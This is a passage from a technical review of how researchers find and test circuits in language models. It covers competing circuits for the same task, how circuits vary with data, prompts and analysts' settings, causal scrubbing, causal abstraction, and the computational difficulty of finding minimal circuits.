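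Three of the 11 are enough for 86.7%. They form a chain from the token vectors to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head presumably attends equally to every token, so it lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the chain gets the right answer in a different way from the intact model, where the head usually lowers the score of the right name.

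When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges, their search found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. They then split the sentences by the order of the names, and for each order the search found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. They conclude that the core is dispensable. But when the order is fixed, the right name is always the first one mentioned or always the second, so a circuit can find it by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated.

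The search target affects how many competing circuits there are. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the search required only the right name, and by 34% when it required circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

A smaller experiment tested every combination of neurons instead of relying on a search algorithm. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. Each test overwrote the subset's activations with those from "Who is the main character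 of The Lion King?" The answer "flips" if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped answers with two disjoint sets that each suffice | Smallest set that flips an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

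Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Disjoint sets were more common when the model was less confident. Of the flipped answers, 13 of 15 had disjoint sets when the model's logit for the right answer was less than 4 above its logit for the intermediate one, compared with 4 of 13 when the margin was 4 or more. This is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and the margins also differed between models.

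Additive effects could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three disjoint sets that each flip it. If the margin is 8, flipping the answer takes nine of the same neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. In Yavuz's data the effects did roughly add up (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), so a disjoint set need not be a separate mechanism.

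Flipping an answer is also weaker evidence than producing one. Activations from an unrelated question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was general disruption. In another of Yavuz's experiments, on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, far more than zeroing random neurons did. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The selected neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they probably carried no information about the particular city.

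### Different edges, same computation

The best reply to the worry about rival circuits is that they may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Niu also worked on the study with Chen and colleagues. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten others, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The prompt sets differed only in how frequent their words were in the model's training text, with one set for each of four frequency bands and a fifth that was mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on three samples of each set in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

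The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest). A researcher who compared only the diagrams could conclude that the model handles rare words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the extra edges do by taking the core of edges found in all five sets and adding the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the set the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own set. The edges found in at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits in all but the smallest model.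 A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token: copy a word from the prompt, or look up an answer memorised in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLP layers. Circuits overlapped by 79% for the same rule but only 21% for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a useful control, but the two rules differ far more than two ways of copying a word would.

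The transfer results show that the extra edges aren't specialised for rare or common words, but the circuits could still work in different ways, because two different mechanisms that can each copy any word would both work on every band. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the last token with the state from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, even when the prompts came from different bands. However, they made these replacements in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the model may already have computed the answer.

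The shared core contains the heads known to do this kind of copying, which is better evidence for a single mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the answer like induction heads had edges in the core. Still, these circuits overlapped much more than Chen and colleagues' pairs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test circuits from a search designed to reduce overlap.

Results also depend on whether a circuit is defined by its edges or its components. Many evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any one of them. This raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. It can make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it hides the difference between two circuits that connect the same components in different ways. For example,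 Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits share 4.1% of their edges but 64% of their components. The 64% overlap isn't strong evidence of a common mechanism, since each circuit uses about 70% of all the components, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

The choice of ablation can also create a difference. With resampling, the added edges helped their own set 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. With zero ablation, this advantage almost disappeared, but the three largest models could barely do the task under that method.

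### What comparing outputs can settle

Different answers to the same prompt are enough to show that two circuits compute different functions, but circuits that agree on every prompt tested may still differ on others. For example, a circuit that always picks the first name and one that discards the repeated name agree on every sentence of the form "Mary and John … John", but disagree on "John and Mary … John". Testing a wider range of prompts can therefore rule out rival circuits.

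But no prompt can separate two circuits that agree on every input, so researchers have to intervene on the intermediate steps. In the invented XOR network, *p* could be an OR gate or an AND gate. Copying its value from a run on 0, 1 into a run on 0, 0 raises the sum *p* + *r* − 3*q* from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. An AND gate would be off for both pairs of inputs, and copying its state would change nothing, so *p* can't be an AND gate. Such tests don't always leave a single explanation, though, since all 159 of Méloux and colleagues' placements had passed them.

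The intervention also leaves three circuits for XOR. All three are correct if the claim is only that a circuit suffices to compute XOR. If the claim is that a circuit contains everything the network uses, Wang and colleagues' completeness test can identify the correct one. Without *p*, the network still computes XOR using *q* and *r*, but the circuit made of *p* and *q* fails. Only the circuit with all three neurons responds as the network does. The smaller circuits exist because the network itself is redundant, so being faithful doesn't make one of them the whole mechanism.

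If head 10.7 helps the three-edge IOI circuit only because zero ablation has cut off the head's queries and keys, then the test has created a competing circuit that the intact model doesn't use. A less disruptive ablation might reveal this, but better prompts wouldn't necessarily do so.

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict a model's behaviour could likewise accept several circuits as explanations of it. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know that there are several, because a second circuit may still produce it after the first is disabled.

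## Whether results repeat across data, prompts and analysts

If a model contains several circuits for one task, a search returns one of them, and a second researcher who uses other prompts or settings may find another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how often this happens. It treats a circuit as an estimate, like the average height in a sample of people, which would differ slightly in another sample.

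### From noisy scores to different circuits

Methods such as EAP-IG score each edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on each prompt separately, for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so an edge that changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average would typically change it by 0.1 to 0.3. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

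Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts is uncertain by about 10%. That hardly matters for the strongest edges, but whether edges near the cut-off are included in the circuit will depend on which prompts were sampled.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 10 edges that share 5 have 15 distinct edges, so they overlap by 5/15, or 33%. They would have to share at least 9 edges to overlap by more than 80%.

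Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. Each sample draws prompts at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They also ran it on new datasets of the same kind and on reworded prompts. The table averages results over the five model-task combinations that all three tests covered (GPT-2 small on IOI, and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI and Greater-Than).

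| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 43% | 38% |
| New dataset | 75% | 16% |
| Reworded prompts | 80% | 15% |

The bootstrap did worst, which is odd because it is meant to imitate drawing new data of the same size. Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. But the bootstrap circuits also matched the model much less well. On IOI, those from the base version of Llama disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Something else about the data, perhaps its size, probably explains part of the gap. The results also varied by task, and on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, all 100 bootstrap samples gave the same circuit.

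Changing the settings could matter more than changing the data. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges, each with outputs that differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. The reported overlap of 8.6% implies that the circuits shared only 3 edges. The IOI circuits in the same comparison overlapped just as little, but they had 3 to 12 edges and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits good enough to publish.

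The circuits still overlap far more than random selection of edges would produce. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits.

### A fault in the scoring

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the variation to the arithmetic of EAP-IG. The method multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed evenly between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their counterexample has two edges whose effects on the output simply add up. Over three equal steps, the first edge behaves like this:

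| Step | Rise in activation | Gradient | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total or average | 5/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

EAP-IG gives this edge a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, although it raises the output by only 0.67. The second edge changes evenly and raises the output by 1, and EAP-IG correctly scores it at 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the less important edge first. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step and adds up the results. CEAP gives the first edge its true value of 0.67.

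A comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG ran each method on four samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset, using three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. So some of the instability comes from a flaw in the scoring that researchers can fix, but fixing it doesn't necessarily make the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour more closely.

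### Different wording, different circuits

CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the two.

Wu's group concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This is hard to reconcile with the 80% overlap that Méloux and colleagues report for reworded prompts. One reason for the difference is that Méloux's group averaged scores over a dataset before choosing edges, while Wu's group compared single prompts. Another is that Méloux's group didn't reword the agreement task, where Wu's group found this split. The agreement templates also differ in grammar, not just wording. One begins "The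 senators like to watch television shows and", and another begins "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes".

Sparse training doesn't seem to make circuits more consistent across prompt templates. Wu and colleagues tested the sparse models from Gao's team on two tasks about Python code. When the task was to choose the right closing quotation mark, circuits for different templates overlapped by 31% in a sparse model and 37% in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. On the other task, the overlap was 39% for both kinds of model.

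Wu and colleagues also warn that a circuit found on one prompt can make the model favor the wrong answer on another. They applied the circuit for the senators sentence to the teachers sentence. The probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones was 0.12 in the intact model, 0.07 with the sentence's own circuit and −0.22 with the borrowed one. However, they don't report this difference for the corrupted prompt, which is the test's starting point. It should also be negative, because that prompt calls for the other verb form. The borrowed circuit may therefore have left the difference near its starting value, which would be a weaker result than a reversal.

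### Transfer between variants of a task

Averaging over prompts can also combine two mechanisms in one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in Llama 3.1 8B by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that box D holds a key and box C holds a rose, and then has to complete "Box D contains the" with "key". The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size from an equal mixture of prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit, so a researcher could not tell from these scores that it contained two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding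 circuit and 28% from both.

To find out whether this can happen within a single task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and ran EAP-IG on each variant separately. They then tested each circuit on the other variants. One comparison in Llama 3.1 8B used three kinds of IOI prompt:

- **Two people:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **Filler:** the same, but with "Mary was talking on the phone" before the last clause
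- **Three people:** Sam joins the trip to the store, John and Mary together give the drink, and the model has to name Sam

| Circuit found on | Tested on two people | Tested on filler | Tested on three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Filler | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three people | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Comparing scores within a column shows whether a circuit transfers. On three-person prompts, the three-person circuit scores 0.98 and the two-person circuit scores 0.57, a shortfall of 0.41. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if the shortfall is larger than chance variation in the test prompts would explain, which is at most about 0.05 here, so the two-person circuit fails on three-person prompts. The three-person circuit scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit does, so transfer between these two works in only one direction.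 The filler and three-person circuits fail on each other's prompts, with shortfalls of 0.24 and 0.06 before rounding.

Over all the tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two only partly overlap. The rule also counts a transfer as successful when the circuit overshoots the model's own behaviour. For example, with eight items to remember, Qwen 2.5's circuit for the last item scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, whose own circuit scored 0.80. These two scores are about equally far from the model's own behaviour. In the other direction, the first item's circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, whose own circuit scored 0.93.

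Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions, 55% for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 58%, so much of the difference between any two circuits is sampling noise.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts by their edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed both ways. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

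The filler prompts resemble those that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 to make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. Rai and colleagues find that filler lowers GPT-2's accuracy from about 99% to 68%. Yet the circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.61 on the filler prompts, slightly better than the 0.56 scored by the circuit found on the filler prompts themselves. The ordinary circuit therefore carries over to these harder prompts, though neither circuit reproduces much more than half of the model's behaviour on them.

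### Prompts that a circuit fits badly

Scores also vary between prompts from one template. Miller and colleagues saw this spread as a reason for caution about the average, but Wu and colleagues consider most of it harmless. They gave each prompt its own circuit and measured how far the circuit's faithfulness score was from 1. Most scores were close to 1, but one was off by about 20. The worst scores came from prompts on which the model barely favours the right answer, which makes the score's denominator close to 0. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

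Circuits of a given size also capture a smaller share of the behaviour on such prompts, so division is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the important edges contribute much less on these prompts, while the minor ones contribute about as much as usual. In an invented example, the circuit's edges contribute 9 on a strong prompt and all the others contribute 1, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the behaviour. On a weak prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 1 and the others still contribute 1, so the circuit accounts for 50%.

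They therefore defend the calculation that Wang and colleagues used, which adds up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing. This gives little weight to prompts with weak behaviour and matches how the search adds up edge scores. That is a good reason not to let a few extreme percentages dominate the result. But when the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong one, even a small gap between the circuit and the model can change the circuit's answer, so predicting the model's answers still requires looking at those prompts.

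### One task analysed 15,840 ways

The comparisons so far each changed one or a few things at a time. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices in combination to test whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion. The motive was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Circuits are one possible source of such an account, but a filing based on one would be of little use if another analyst with the same model and software would have filed something incompatible.

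The design is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports how far the results agree. Mahale used the IOI task in GPT-2 small and took all the options from published implementations:

1. seven ways of scoring the edges
2. seven kinds of ablation
3. four kinds of corrupted prompt, for the five ablations that use one
4. two versions of the prompts
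5. five random seeds, which determine the prompts sampled
6. four measures for evaluating the circuit
7. three thresholds for deciding its size

The ablations and corrupted prompts make 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, so the grid has 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications. One way of scoring edges crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study was testing, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 yielded a claim. In the other 52%, no circuit met the threshold.

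Mahale registered the plan before the main run, including the decision rules and a draft abstract for either outcome. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The main result is the share of pairs of specifications whose statements differ. If ten specifications all produced the same size, but six produced "early" and four produced "late", 24 of the 45 pairs would differ, or 53%.

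| Comparison | Pairs whose statements differ |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation measure | 59.4% |
| Statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement names only the layers | 38.2% |

The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the specifications. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28%. Neither reached the 80% agreement that Mahale had set as the loosest standard for filing a claim. Fixing any one choice raised agreement only slightly. Fixing the evaluation measure raised it the most, and fixing the random seed barely changed it (0.1 points), so for statements this coarse the analyst's settings mattered far more than the sample of prompts.

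The circuits were even less alike, with a median overlap of 4%. This is mostly because their sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. By the study's counts of each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs, so those pairs couldn't overlap by more than 4% even if one circuit contained the other. The differences in size alone would therefore produce a median close to 4%, so the low overlap is poor evidence that the analysts found different mechanisms.

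The comparison at equal size is fairer, and there the circuits found by the search gave more consistent statements than random ones did, so the search does find something. But the 27.1% is an average over two very different size ranges. Circuits with 5,000 edges or more all gave the same statement, while among smaller circuits of equal size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed when the statement included the size class. The agreement among large circuits doesn't show that their shared statement is informative, because random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every head and MLP layer and also all give the same statement.

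Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges did the same thing on their copying task. To test whether this was also true of these circuits, Mahale checked whether they got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy. For comparison, two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. This counts against treating the circuits as interchangeable, although different ablations could also cause different mistakes in the same circuit.

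Many of these circuits would not have persuaded a careful analyst. A third of them had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Discarding specifications also skewed the sample. Nearly all the specifications that measured the damage from removing a circuit were kept, but only 22% of those that measured what the circuit could do alone. The first group therefore makes up 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%, an imbalance Mahale discloses. Requiring every circuit to do the task reasonably well would probably reduce the disagreement, but the study doesn't show by how much.

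The study also has one author and tests one model on one task. Mahale had registered a replication on another small model, Pythia 160M, but had not run it when the study appeared in August 2026.

### What to report with a circuit

The easiest precaution is to run the search many times. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across runs exceeds 80%. In their experiments, only one of eight combinations of model and task met this threshold. The threshold treats all edges alike, so a circuit with a stable core could fail if its other edges vary between runs. Researchers could also publish how often each edge appears across the runs, to show which edges are stable.

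Analysts also need to check whether results hold under different settings. Mahale proposes that they list every setting a competent person could defend, turn each resulting circuit into a claim by a fixed rule, and report how many of the results support the claim they make. This avoids having to decide which setting is correct. The weakness is that an analyst who lists only similar settings will get high agreement.

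A claim should also name the kinds of prompt that researchers used to find and test the circuit. Researchers describing Llama's two-person IOI circuit, for example, would report that it recovers 90% of the behaviour on two-person sentences and 57% on three-person sentences.

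## Stricter tests: whole explanations, proofs and known answers

Reporting every setting and every kind of prompt shows how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices, but the analyst can still be wrong about what its parts do. A faithfulness test replaces only what lies outside the circuit, so mislabeling a head inside it doesn't change the score. Researchers have therefore looked for stricter tests. Some check every claim in an explanation at once, some give a mathematical proof, and some use models whose circuit is known because someone built it in.

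### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test of a whole explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph, matches each node to a part of the model, and states what each part computes. The explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the test swaps all of them at once.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to say whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks with OR, and C is irrelevant. One round of scrubbing goes like this:

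1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true.
2. Draw another input for which D should be true, say (1, 8, 2). If the hypothesis is right, D's output on this input is as good as its output on the first.
3. On (1, 8, 2), A should be false and B true. Draw a separate input for each: (2, 9, 4) for A, because its first number is also at most 3, and (0, 7, 7) for B, because its second number is also above 3.
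4. A should depend on the first number alone, so keep the 2 and take A's other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the 7.
5. Give C a random input, since its output shouldn't matter.
6. Let D compute its output from all this and compare it with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "true". If A actually checks whether the first number is above 5, some rounds will replace an 8 with a 4, and the model may then wrongly answer "false". Over many rounds, the researcher measures the loss, or how wrong the model's answers are. Researchers usually convert this loss to a percentage, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the inputs. If those losses are 0.2 and 2.2 and the scrubbed model's loss is 0.7, the explanation recovers (2.2 − 0.7) / (2.2 − 0.2), or 75%.

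Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation was that two heads check that the string starts with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. With an added account of how the first two heads get their information, the explanation recovered 88% of the performance. With one for the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both, 72%. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, up to 51 different inputs in a single run here, so its errors have more chances to lower performance.

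The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The textbook account, in which the induction head relies on a first-layer head that records the previous token, recovered only 35% of the performance on web text where induction tends to help. The researchers then revised the account so that the induction head could compare three tokens in a row instead of one and use more of the first layer's output. They also treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. These changes raised the figure to 86%.

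Part of that increase comes from the method itself. Each change let the induction head depend on more things, which ruled out some swaps. A hypothesis that everything matters would rule out all swaps and score 100%, so a score means little unless we know how detailed the explanation is. A few months after the work appeared, a Redwood Research researcher who had worked on it wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". An explanation that recovers half of the performance could be mostly right with some small parts missing, or basically wrong.

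### Errors that cancel

A wrong explanation can also recover all of the performance. Suppose a model should add a number *a* and a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but its answer is always 1 too high. Its average error is 1. Now take the false hypothesis that the model ignores *b*, so scrubbing replaces *b* with its value from a random input:

| Original *b* | *b* after the swap | Model's answer | Right answer | Error |
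|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *a* + 1 | *a* | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | *a* + 2 | *a* | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | *a* + 1 | *a* + 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *a* + 2 | *a* + 1 | 1 |

The average error is still 1, so the hypothesis scores 100%, although the model uses *b* every time. The swap raises the error in one case and lowers it by the same amount in another. Checking each case separately would reveal the problem, and so would squaring the errors, because the average squared error would rise from 1 to 1.5. If the model had made no errors before the swap, no swap could have lowered the error in any case, so any errors the swap caused would have raised the average.

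In a related example from Redwood Research, an explanation of the IOI circuit that omits the negative heads makes the rest of the circuit look better than it is, which can hide the absence of other heads. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most, to expose anything important that was left out.

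Few people have adopted the method. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris still calls its score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he says the team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the poor results. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size, and he suspects that researchers avoid the test because it makes their explanations look bad. However, one commenter who scrubbed a published explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic reports that it held up quite well.

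### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that shouldn't change the answer. In tests of causal abstraction, researchers make swaps that should change it, and they predict the new answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory, in which an algorithm explains a network if it is a faithful simplification of what the network does. In practice, the two have to respond alike to matching interventions.

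Suppose a hypothetical network computes (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and the hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b* to get a sum *S*, then multiplies *S* by *c*. The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 4), for which *S* is 3 and the answer is 12, and a source input, (4, 5, 2), for which *S* is 9 and the answer is 18. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes *S* from the source, it gives 9 × 4 = 36. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also give 36 when the researcher copies whatever holds *S* from the source run into the base run. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

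The hard part is finding what holds *S*. Suppose the network has two neurons, *h*₁ = *S* + *c* and *h*₂ = *S* − *c*, and outputs (*h*₁² − *h*₂²) / 4, which equals *S* × *c*.

| Copied from the source run | *h*₁ and *h*₂ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 and −1 | 12 |
| *h*₁ | 11 and −1 | 30 |
| *h*₂ | 7 and 7 | 0 |
| Both neurons | 11 and 7 | 18 |
| Half of *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 13 and 5 | 36 |

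Half the sum of the two neurons holds *S* and half their difference holds *c*, though neither neuron holds *S* on its own. Copying the half-sum and leaving the half-difference unchanged gives the predicted 36. Researchers call the conversion from neuron activations to these combinations an alignment map. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activation space to find such combinations. Someone still has to propose the algorithm, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong hypotheses can miss existing structure. Low accuracy therefore counts against the proposed alignment but doesn't show that the network lacks the variable.

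### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

High accuracy is also open to doubt, because the map itself may be doing the computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which means the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore work out which input was given, supply whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs, and convert the result back into activations that make the network give the required answer.

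In practice, they also reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the IOI task by using non-linear maps on untrained language models with random weights. They also found good alignments for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. So this accuracy can be 100% even when the network has no mechanism for the task.

The usual reply is to restrict the map. A rotation can only recombine activations and can't act as a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't apply to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues more generally that researchers have to decide which operations on a network count as evidence that it implements an algorithm, and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. One reason to prefer linear maps is that if a weighted sum can extract some information,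 a later part of the network can probably read it easily too. The random-weights result also fits this reply. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to match the IOI algorithm perfectly, which suggests that the map's complexity carries information that accuracy alone doesn't.

However, networks may not store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks whose memory for a sequence of symbols is clearly non-linear, but reports no known example, as of 2025, of a pretrained large language model with a confirmed causal variable of this kind. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear. If they are right, researchers who allow only rotations will miss real variables, but there is no agreed way to decide how much more flexibility to allow.

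Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model reads it. To illustrate with invented numbers, let *g* be the new neuron's activation, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let *n* be the activation that decides the verb, −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". After "The man next to the counter", both are −1. A linear map can describe the same state by *g* and *n* − *g*, which are −1 and 0. Suppose a researcher copies *g* from "The woman next to the counter" and leaves *n* − *g* at 0. Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 1, so the model says "are". The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural.

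This resembles the illusion with Rome and Paris, in which patching activated a number that is always 0 in normal use. Here the model uses *n* all the time, so checking for dormant activations wouldn't catch the error. The error is still easy to find, because the model outputs "is" on an ordinary prompt about one woman. A false feature that happened to fit the model's ordinary answers would be harder to find. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds spurious features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it uses linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that an explanation has to pass interchange tests, but passing them isn't enough.

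### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

All of these tests check only a sample of inputs and swaps. A proof would cover every case, but the number of possible circuits is an obstacle. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many questions of the form "which circuit does this?" are intractable even for simple multi-layer networks. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact answer grows so fast with the network's size that faster computers hardly help. Some real networks may be easier, but no algorithm is guaranteed to give an exact answer quickly for every network.

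The difficulty depends on what "smallest" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four standards, and the number of faithfulness checks varies enormously between them:

| Standard | What it guarantees | Checks for *n* components |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | The circuit breaks if it loses some particular component | About log₂ *n* |
| Locally minimal | It breaks if it loses any one component | Up to about *n*²/2 |
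| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | *n*, under a condition explained below |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components | No fast general method |

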